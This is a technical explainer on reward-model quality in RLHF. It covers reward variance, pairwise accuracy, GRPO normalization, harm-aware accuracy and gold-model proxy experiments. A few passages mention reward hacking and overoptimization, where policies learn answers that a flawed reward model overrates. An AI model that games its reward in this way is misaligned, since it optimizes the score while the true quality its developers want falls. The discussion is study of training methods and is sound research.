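The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer to each prompt. An answer's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers to the prompt. Let $\bar r$ be the policy's average score on a prompt. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of this average with respect to the logit of answer $y$ is

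$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

An answer's logit moves quickly only if the policy gives that answer often and its score is far from the average. If all the common answers have similar scores, their logits move slowly because their scores are close to the average, and the logits of the other answers move slowly because the policy rarely gives them.

The reward variance measures how far the scores spread:

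$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(\hat r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))^2\big].$$

Like on-policy accuracy, the second form averages over pairs of independent draws from the policy. But it uses the size of each score difference instead of its sign, and it doesn't involve the true reward. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the variance by a million without changing the accuracy. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the variance unchanged but turns an accuracy of 100% into 0%.

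Language models produce answers token by token, with logits that come from a neural network. For these policies, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that if scores lie between −1 and 1, the gradient for a prompt has a length of at most

$$6\,L\,S\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat r)^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $S$ measures how strongly the network's parameters affect its logits. The proof splits the answers into those that score within $c$ of the average and the rest. The first group contributes at most $2LSc$ to the gradient. The second group has a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$ by Chebyshev's inequality, so it contributes at most $4LS\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ gives the result.

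A simple argument not in the paper gives a better exponent. The gradient is the average of $(\hat r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and the length of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is at most $2LS$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $2LS$ times the average distance between a score and $\bar r$, and that average is at most the standard deviation of the scores. For a variance of $10^{-6}$, this bound is 30 times smaller than the published one.

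PPO has the same problem because its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each iteration. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve it either. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute very little compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues tested two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks. In three of its seven datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance although their average reward was low, and reinforcement learning barely changed their rewards. Raising the learning rate or encouraging more random answers did not solve the problem. Supervised finetuning, which trains the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, was more effective because it changes which answers are likely. On some datasets, finetuning on 1% of the prompts was enough to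 reach 96% of the reward achieved by finetuning on all of them.

### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues rule this out. They analyse gradient flow, an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps and knows the exact gradient. Let $v$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that for any prompt and any reward function with values between −1 and 1, the time until the policy's expected reward has risen by $\gamma$ is at least

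$$\frac{\min\{1-\exp(-\gamma/9),\;1-\exp(-7/(3\lambda))\}}{8L^2S^2}\;v^{-1/3},$$

where $\lambda$ is the KL penalty coefficient and $S$ is now the largest sensitivity that occurs during that time. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the score. If the reward model barely separates the likely answers, neither can rise quickly.

The proof shows that the variance grows at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power. A low variance therefore stays low for a long time. During that time the gradient stays small and the parameters hardly move, so no expected reward can change much.

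Using the better gradient bound in the same proof improves $v^{-1/3}$ to $v^{-1/2}$. The exponent cannot be any larger in magnitude, because without a KL penalty, dividing every score by 100 divides the variance by 10,000 and makes gradient flow exactly 100 times slower.

The theorem describes how training time scales but cannot predict how long a run will take. For answers of up to 512 tokens, $L^2$ is over 260,000, so the guaranteed minimum is probably far below the actual time. The sensitivity $S$ might also grow during training and offset a low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it did not happen in their experiments, where variance still predicted how fast the reward rose.

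### Perfect accuracy with slow training

Comparing two reward models also requires an upper limit on training time for the faster one. Such a limit is hard to prove for neural networks, so the next two theorems assume tabular policies, again with gradient flow.

The first reward model orders every pair correctly, but all its scores lie between 0 and $1/T$, so the time to raise true reward by $\gamma$ is at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second reward model gives a score of 1 to one answer, $y^+$, whose true reward exceeds the average under the initial policy $\pi_0$ by more than $\gamma$. It gives all other answers scores near 0 and ranks them in reverse order of true reward. It orders a pair correctly only if the pair contains $y^+$, so its accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal Y|$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers, or 0.2% with 1,000 answers.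 But if the KL penalty is weak enough, the time to gain $\gamma$ is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^+)$. Only $y^+$ scores above the average, so training keeps raising its probability, and the reversed order of the other answers does little harm.

The theorem's full version allows almost any two accuracies, measured on any distribution of pairs, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that accuracy slows training. But the second guarantee requires the initial policy to produce $y^+$ reasonably often. If $y^+$ appears once in a billion answers, the bound on training time is too large to be useful.

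Training with the first reward model can be slow even if its scores are not all tiny. Razin and colleagues point out that it can give a high score to an answer that the initial policy almost never produces, as long as the likely answers have similar scores. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −1 and every fluent answer between 0.90 and 0.91, in the correct order. Its scores span almost the whole range, but for a policy that always writes fluently, their variance is at most 0.000025.

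The variance therefore depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Suppose a programming question has two good solutions, one in Python and one in C. One reward model scores the Python solution 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for the C solution. A policy that often gives the Python solution and almost never the C solution learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives the C solution and almost never the Python solution. Razin and colleagues prove this for two families of initial policies that all have the same expected true reward, so the difference cannot be due to one family starting out better. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy must be wrong for at least one of the two families.

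### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with the open reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. It orders every pair correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to the answers to each of those prompts.

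Each reward model's scores were divided by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, to put the models on the same scale. Each model's total variance is then 1, so its reward variance is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 0.660 |
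| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 |

About three quarters of the variation in the true reward came from differences between prompts, which no policy can change.

They then trained Pythia with RLOO, sampling two answers per prompt. The perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

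After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The correlation was highest, at 0.940, for the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs. Combining the two plausibly helps because variance affects how fast the policy moves, while accuracy affects whether it moves toward higher true reward.

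These correlations rest on only six reward models. Among the five that the researchers trained, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 in the table, so any evidence that variance matters more than accuracy has to come from the artificial one. That model is also the reason the correlation with accuracy is negative. It gives almost no signal on half of the prompts, so using it is similar to training on the true reward with half of the data. This is a fair test of the theorem, but real reward models may not fail in this way.

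The other versions of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, gave weaker correlations with the gain in true reward.

| Version | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first finetuned on UltraFeedback answers | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
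| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

In the third version, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little. In the last version, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by its typical spread within a prompt, and on-policy accuracy then predicted the gain better than variance did. The combined measure was the best or tied for the best, by a wide margin, in four of the five versions, and was only slightly ahead in the third.

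Variance correlated much more strongly with the gain in the score used for training (0.982 in the main experiment). Part of this correlation is automatic, because if two policies improve by the same amount relative to their starting answers, the score rises more under the reward model whose scores are more spread out. The gain in true reward is therefore the more meaningful test.

### Public reward models

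In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B after supervised finetuning.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Gain in score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.500 | 0.716 | 0.487 | 0.280 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.562 | 0.737 | 0.484 | 0.278 |
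| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.898 | 0.274 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Training against it raised its own score the most but the true reward the least. With RLOO, it had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in score for all six language models, but never the largest gain in true reward. High variance makes the policy change quickly, which doesn't help if the reward model often ranks the policy's outputs incorrectly.

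The best reward model varied between language models, as the theorem about initial policies suggests. However, some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and the same reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, was best for all three of the larger language models. On-policy accuracy predicted the best reward model better here than in the Pythia experiment. For four of the six language models, the reward model with the largest gain in true reward also had the highest on-policy accuracy or tied for it. For a fifth, the most accurate reward model's gain fell short of the largest by less than the variation between runs. Accuracy may have mattered more because none of these reward models had as low a variance, relative to the others, as the artificial one did.

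### Does normalization solve the problem?

Multiplying all scores by a constant, the crudest way to spread them out, may not help when training is slow because the scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found the same trends as before. They suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies. The Adam optimizer probably also contributes, since it cancels most of the effect of any constant factor.

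GRPO's normalization is more promising because it cancels any constant factor separately for each prompt. The artificial reward model from the Pythia experiment should therefore train the policy about as fast as the true reward does. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with exact averages, GRPO divides each prompt's plain gradient by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. RLOO doesn't normalize this way, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO subtracts the average score but omits the division.

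With two answers per prompt, the division removes the size of the score difference and leaves only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. Leaving ties and the KL penalty aside, a pair that the reward model orders correctly produces the same update as it would under the true reward, and a misordered pair produces the opposite update. Accuracy on the current policy's answers is then the share of sampled pairs that push the policy in the right direction. In this case, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can't be slower than training with the true reward.

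Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat part of the comparison of public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest gain in score for all three language models they tested, but not the largest gain in true reward. They did not include the artificial low-variance reward model, so these runs don't show whether training with a perfectly accurate reward model can still be slow under GRPO. For finetuned Llama-3.2-1B, the gains in true reward were between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank the four reward models.

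Normalization helps less when the low variance comes from good answers being rare. Suppose a reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for all others, and the policy is correct with probability $p$, so the variance is $p(1-p)$. Ge and colleagues prove that if the question has a single correct answer and the policy's logits are linear in its parameters, the plain gradient is at most proportional to the variance, rather than to its square root. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves a bound proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the bound on the plain gradient shrinks by a factor of about 25 and the bound on the normalized gradient by a factor of about 5.

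Small groups of samples limit the benefit further. At $p=0.01$, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so they provide no signal even with normalization. If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, its standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges the update by a factor of at most about three.

Dividing by a small number also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, all else equal. When all the likely answers to a prompt are about equally good, the small differences between their scores may be mostly the reward model's errors, and GRPO gives them as much weight as real differences on other prompts. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers added a small extra reward to the training of language-model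 agents. GRPO's normalization cancelled the coefficient meant to keep this reward small. Changing the coefficient tenfold made no clear difference, and training collapsed in every run.

A further objection is that normalization changes the goal of training. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that dividing by a standard deviation that differs between prompts breaks the usual guarantees of convergence. For right-or-wrong rewards, a short calculation shows that, with exact averages, the normalized gradient is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. GRPO therefore increases the average of this quantity instead of the average of $p$. Suppose the policy can improve from 1% to 5% correct on one question or from 50% to 58% on another, but not both. The second improvement adds twice as much to the average reward, but the first adds more to GRPO's objective (0.25 against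 0.16).

Despite these drawbacks, normalization can speed up training. In the theory of Ge and colleagues, GRPO has a better convergence bound than unnormalized training if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The bound assumes exact gradients and no interference between prompts. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the two methods performed equally well at first. After 300 steps, GRPO led by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, normalization made no clear difference. The reward in these experiments was an automatic check of the answer, so they don't test whether normalization helps with an imperfect reward model.

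### Slow training and regret at convergence

Low reward variance slows improvement, while ranking errors can limit how good the policy gets. Suppose every prompt has two answers with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy starts by giving each half the time. One reward model orders the answers correctly on 80% of the prompts, always with a score difference of 1. Another orders them correctly on every prompt, but with a score difference of only 0.01. For a tabular policy trained by gradient flow without a KL penalty, the regret against the best possible policy changes as follows.

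| Training time | Regret, 80% accuracy and large differences | Regret, 100% accuracy and small differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 330 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 660 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A developer who stops at time 7 gets a far better policy from the less accurate reward model, but a developer who can train a hundred times longer should use the more accurate one. The theorems about reward variance apply to the top of the table, and those about optimal policies to the bottom.

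Razin and colleagues saw signs of the same reversal in the Pythia experiment. The true reward levelled off earlier when policies were trained on learned reward models than when they were trained on the true reward, and in long runs it could fall. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Developers often train for only a few epochs, partly to avoid such a fall, which favours reward models that raise the true reward quickly.

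However, longer training makes up for low variance only if the KL penalty is weak, because close scores also keep the penalized optimum near the base policy. With a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy for the perfectly accurate reward model in the example gives the better answer only 55% of the time, so its regret never falls below 0.45. The policy trained on the less accurate reward model still reaches a regret of 0.20. The accurate reward model eventually leads to lower regret only if the coefficient is below about 0.007.

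## Which ranking errors harm policy-gradient training

In April 2026, researchers at Princeton University published a theory that sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. Some errors slow the rise in true reward, some make almost no difference, and a few speed it up. Neither reward variance nor pairwise accuracy shows which errors matter during training.

### How an answer gains probability

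The theory concerns a single prompt and a linear softmax policy. Each answer $y$ has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights. Let $\bar r$ be the policy's current average score, and call $A(y)=\hat r(y)-\bar r$ the advantage of answer $y$. Under gradient flow without a KL penalty, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

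The first term is the answer's effect on its own logit, and the sum is the effect of the other answers on that logit. Raising the logit of $z$ raises the logit of $y$ if their features are similar, and lowers it if their features point in opposite directions.

The main results assume orthonormal features, which means that each answer's feature vector has length 1 and the vectors of any two different answers have an inner product of zero. The sum is then zero, and the policy behaves like the tabular policy in the theorems about reward variance.

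### Errors that make little difference

Suppose the average score is 0.5 and the reward model ranks two poor answers in the wrong order, scoring them 0.1 and 0.3. Gradient flow never lowers the average score, so both answers keep a negative advantage and both logits keep falling. (An answer's probability can still rise for a while if the logit of a more common answer falls faster.) The mistake lowers accuracy but hardly affects what the policy learns, provided both answers really are poor. If one is excellent, the policy learns to avoid it because its score is below average.

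Wrong scores for improbable answers also do little damage at first. Let $Z$ be the set of answers with wrong scores, $\Delta$ the largest error among them, and $B$ the length of the longest feature list. The researchers compare training on the reward model with training on the true reward. Up to time $T$, the two policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any set of answers, provided that the initial policy satisfies

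$$\pi_0(Z)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta}\,\exp(-10\,B^2\,T).$$

The proof has two steps. First, no answer's probability can grow faster than $\exp(4B^2t)$, so the answers in $Z$ stay rare for a while. Second, while they are rare, the two gradients are nearly equal, and any gap between the two sets of weights grows at most like $\exp(6B^2t)$. Multiplying the two factors gives the 10 in the exponent.

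The condition becomes far stricter as training gets longer. Suppose a common answer has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0, while a terrible answer has a true reward of −1 but a score of 1, and appears once in two million draws. With orthonormal features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee lasts only until a training time of about 1, but solving the equation for these two answers shows that the terrible one needs a time of about a million to reach a probability of 1%. The guarantee is so conservative because it also covers related features, where learning about common answers can also raise the probability of rare ones.

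Best-of-N with many millions of draws would almost certainly return this terrible answer, but a short training run would hardly ever produce it. So whether an error on a rare answer matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model and for how long.

### How a wrong score can speed up training

The most surprising result concerns answers that are decent but not the best. In the researchers' example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a decent answer has 0.8, and three bad answers each have −1. The policy starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the decent one 50% and each bad one 15%, so the average reward is 0.

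If the scores equal the true rewards, the logit of the best answer rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and that of the decent answer at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The decent answer becomes more probable and all the others less so, including the best one. As the policy comes to give the decent answer almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer then has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability, so its logit barely changes.

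Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the decent answer a score of −1. The initial average score is −0.9, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.9 and every other answer has a negative advantage. The policy moves straight to the best answer. The table shows the policy's true value in both cases. These values are approximate; they come from a numerical solution of the equations and do not appear in the paper.

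| Training time | Scores equal to the true rewards | Decent answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the correct scores, the true value takes until a time of roughly 34,000 to pass 0.9. Before then, the probability of the best answer falls to about 0.02% and recovers. On pairs from the initial policy, the correct scores are 100% accurate and the wrong scores are 55% accurate, because the wrong scores tie the decent answer with the bad ones. The correct scores also have higher initial reward variance (0.82 against 0.19), but it collapses later, when the policy gives the decent answer nearly every time.

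The benefit of the error depends on when training stops. The error does a lot of harm if training stops at time 5, and it has no benefit if training can continue to time 100,000. It also helps only if the policy already gives the best answer often enough to learn it.

The theorem describes what happens as $\pi_0(y^\star)$, the initial probability of the best answer, shrinks. The target is any true value between the decent answer's and the best one's. With correct scores, the time to reach it is at least proportional to

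$$\pi_0(y^\star)^{-14/13},$$

and with the decent answer scored as low as the bad ones, it is at most proportional to $\pi_0(y^\star)^{-1}$. The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit.

The proof of the lower bound first shows that the best answer keeps losing probability until the average reward is very close to the decent answer's reward. By then, all answers other than the decent one have a total probability of at most about $\pi_0(y^\star)^{14/13}$. The gradient norm is at most proportional to this probability, so the policy needs time at least proportional to the inverse of this probability to move away from the decent answer.

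The exponents are so close that reducing $\pi_0(y^\star)$ by a factor of a million increases the ratio between the times that the theorem guarantees by a factor of only about three. The actual delay can be much longer. In the example, a short calculation shows that it grows as the fourth power of $1/\pi_0(y^\star)$ when this probability is small, so halving the probability makes the delay about 16 times as long.

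The formal assumptions don't quite match the example, since they require the initial policy to give the decent answer at least 80% of the time. But small linear policies trained from the example's starting point, with $\pi_0(y^\star)$ at 5%, 10% and 15%, also stalled on the decent answer as predicted. The delay was longer when the best answer was initially rarer. The same happened with gradients estimated from sampled answers instead of computed exactly.

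### Errors that slow training or misdirect it

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. According to the theory, scoring a bad answer below the best one but above the policy's average score can also be harmful. If the bad answer is initially more likely than the best one, the policy can stall on it, just as it stalls on a decent answer.

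This can happen even when the reward model orders every pair correctly. In a modified version of the example, the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, −0.9 for the second and −1 for the rest, while the reward model's scores are still 1, 0.8 and −1. Its only error is that it scores the second answer too close to the best one, and a policy that maximized the scores would have no regret. But training on the scores again takes a time of roughly 34,000 before the policy gives the best answer half the time, and the policy's true value is about −0.9 for most of that period. Training on the true rewards would take a time of about 10.

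A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a policy slowly if it scores a common bad answer too high, even when the initial reward variance is high.

### Related answers and many prompts

Real language models have related features, which can reverse the conclusions drawn for orthonormal features. If the decent answer's features point away from the best answer's, each step toward the decent answer also lowers the best answer's logit, so the delay is longer than in the orthonormal case. For some starting points, the policy provably never gets above the decent answer's reward, even though some choice of weights would make it almost always give the best answer.

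If the two answers have similar features, raising the logit of the decent one also raises that of the best. Under further conditions on the features, training on the true rewards reaches the target in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^\star)$, without the long stall. If the features are similar enough, giving the decent answer a low score prevents success, because lowering its logit also holds down the best answer's logit. If the true rewards are 1 and 0.8 and the policy initially gives the decent answer 80% of the time, the true value then never exceeds 0.84. Underrating a mathematical proof with one gap could be harmful because it probably resembles the complete proof, while underrating a polite refusal to attempt the problem might help because the refusal probably doesn't resemble that proof.

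The theory is also limited to one prompt at a time, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies training in which the policy's own most common answer to each problem is treated as correct. Many of these labels are wrong, but a wrong label matters only when the errors across a batch of prompts push the weights in the same direction. In the paper's measurements they mostly did not, because the errors were sparse and specific to particular prompts. The experiments used one language model with two runs per reward, and over the nine steps measured, the errors built up slightly faster than independent errors would.

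A reward model's errors may not cancel out across prompts. A model that overrates long answers makes the same mistake on every prompt, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts that errors do the most harm when they recur across many prompts. A stall or benefit calculated for one prompt could therefore disappear in a large, varied batch if the errors are unrelated, or grow stronger if they have a common cause.

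### Harm-aware accuracy

The Princeton researchers used the theory to modify pairwise accuracy. Take a dataset $S$ in which each entry has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more worse answers $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$. Let $\bar r(x)$ be the average score of answers sampled from the initial policy (the researchers used ten per prompt). Harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\,\bar r(x)\big\}\Big].$$

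Ordinary accuracy counts an entry as correct only if the preferred answer scores above all the worse ones. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every worse answer scores below the policy's average, since training will not favour those answers. It is therefore never lower than ordinary accuracy on the same data, but it depends on the policy, unlike ordinary accuracy on stored answers.

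Harm-aware accuracy counts some serious errors as correct. For example, an excellent preferred answer may score even further below the average than the worse ones, so the policy will learn to avoid it. The researchers say only that such errors may be harmless, because a preference dataset doesn't show how good the preferred answer is. Harm-aware accuracy also doesn't detect the stall in the example with true rewards of 1, −0.9 and −1, where both measures are 100% because every pair is in the right order.

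### Predicting which reward model trains the best policy

To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models with RLOO on about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using 13 public reward models. ArmoRM served as the true reward. They repeated each combination three times and measured the gain in true reward. They then computed the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this gain. This correlation compares only how the reward models rank on each.

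They also report what they call regret, which differs from the regret of a policy. It is the percentage of the largest gain among the 13 training runs that a developer gives up by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. Because the comparison is not with the best possible policy, this selection regret can be zero even if all 13 policies are poor. The values below come from the published gains and accuracies, after rounding.

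| Language model | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Selection regret, accuracy | Selection regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama models, but not for the other two. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly identical, presumably because the untuned model's answers score so low that few stored answers fall below their average. The researchers report that no correlation reached 0.4. With only 13 reward models, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.3 in either direction, so even the improvements for the Llama models are uncertain. Both reductions in selection regret occur because harm-aware accuracy ranks GRM-Llama-3.2-3B first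 instead of another reward model.

Further experiments support the direction of the result, though not necessarily its size. The trends were similar with a different set of prompts, with a different reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model judging the answers. All versions of accuracy predicted the gain much less well when computed on the benchmark RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

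Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the failure of one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, with Llama-3.2-1B. Its accuracy was 83%, higher than that of seven of the other twelve reward models, and it produced the largest gain of all 13 for OLMo. But it lowered Llama's true reward by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.3 and 0.5. The GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Harm-aware accuracy for this pairing was 85%, the same as for a reward model that worked well. The policy probably learned to give answers that the reward model overrates and that don't resemble the stored ones, so neither measure could detect the problem.

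The researchers also tried giving more weight to entries whose answers were more probable under the policy, since errors on improbable answers should matter less. This didn't consistently help. They suggest that improbable answers are not a main reason why accuracy predicts the gain so poorly, but the test is weak because the weights barely separate likely answers from unlikely ones. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers used each answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean) instead of its full probability. Two long answers can have similar averages even if one is billions of times more likely than the other.

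### Rewards for partly correct answers

The same theory applies when a program checks the answers instead of a learned reward model. If an answer has to satisfy two constraints, a developer can give 0.5 for each one satisfied, or 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. With 0.5 for each, a policy that often satisfies one constraint but rarely both may stall on partly correct answers, which play the role of the decent answer.

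In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on prompts that each set two constraints on the response. In one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy than the other, giving partial reward for meeting just one could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work.

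However, all-or-nothing rewards were unreliable. In the uneven setting, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs. In the others it learned neither, because it sampled too few fully correct answers. For other uneven pairs, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial rewards but sometimes failed with all-or-nothing rewards. The researchers also cite earlier work in which the policy almost never gave a fully correct answer at first. In that work, starting with partial rewards and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

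## Experiments comparing accuracy with policy regret

The theorems bound the regret possible at a given accuracy. To measure how much occurs in practice, researchers optimize policies against many reward models and compare each model's accuracy with the regret of the resulting policy. Accuracy helps distinguish good reward models from bad ones but is a poor guide for choosing among good ones, particularly when the optimizer is PPO.

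### A reward model in place of the true reward

Measuring regret requires the true reward, so many of these experiments use a strong "gold" reward model in its place, and train weaker proxy models on data it has labeled. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this design to Leo Gao and colleagues. Researchers optimize a policy against each proxy, then score the policy's answers with the gold model to get the regret. To get the accuracy, they compare how the proxy and the gold model rank a set of test pairs.

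The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, because human preferences are presumably too complex for any proxy to reproduce exactly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model for proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For proxies of about 3 billion, it switched to GPT-4.1 Nano to keep the gold model stronger than the proxy.

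With this design, researchers can compute the true reward of any answer at any point in training. They can also optimize a second policy against the gold model to measure how much true reward there was to gain. Two proxies with the same accuracy but different regrets are enough to prove that accuracy doesn't determine regret.

The main weakness is that the gold model may share the proxies' faults. If both score long answers too highly, a policy that learns to write long answers will appear to have low regret. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses two gold models, which are versions of the same reward model built on different language models. They agree on 91.4% of test pairs, but three other language models used as judges agree with the gold reward on only 85% to 87%. Proxies built on Qwen also predicted the gold labels about as well with 3,000 labelled pairs as proxies built on Llama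 did with 20,000. This may be because Qwen is a better starting point, or because one of the gold models is also built on Qwen, which could make its labels easier for those proxies to predict.

If a gold model disagrees with people on 14% of pairs, a proxy with 80% accuracy against the gold model could have anywhere from 66% to 94% accuracy against people. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating under its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its rating under the gold model fell from 803 to 502. The paper reports this as a divergence between the two models and, appropriately, does not claim that people would have liked the answers less.

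Using human judges would not entirely solve the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval would then supply both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the same mistakes would affect both. The result would still depend on the optimizer and its settings.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

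In 2024, Wen and colleagues varied this design by replacing the single gold model with ten reward models. Each served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same roughly 105,000 preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against every reward model, both by best-of-1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and regret by the normalised drop ratio, the share of the attainable gain in true reward that the policy achieved.

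The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The abstract calls the relation weak, which seems to understate it, although the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and so are far from independent. However, the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. The reciprocal of its policy's rank (1 for first, 1/2 for second, and so on) averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO.

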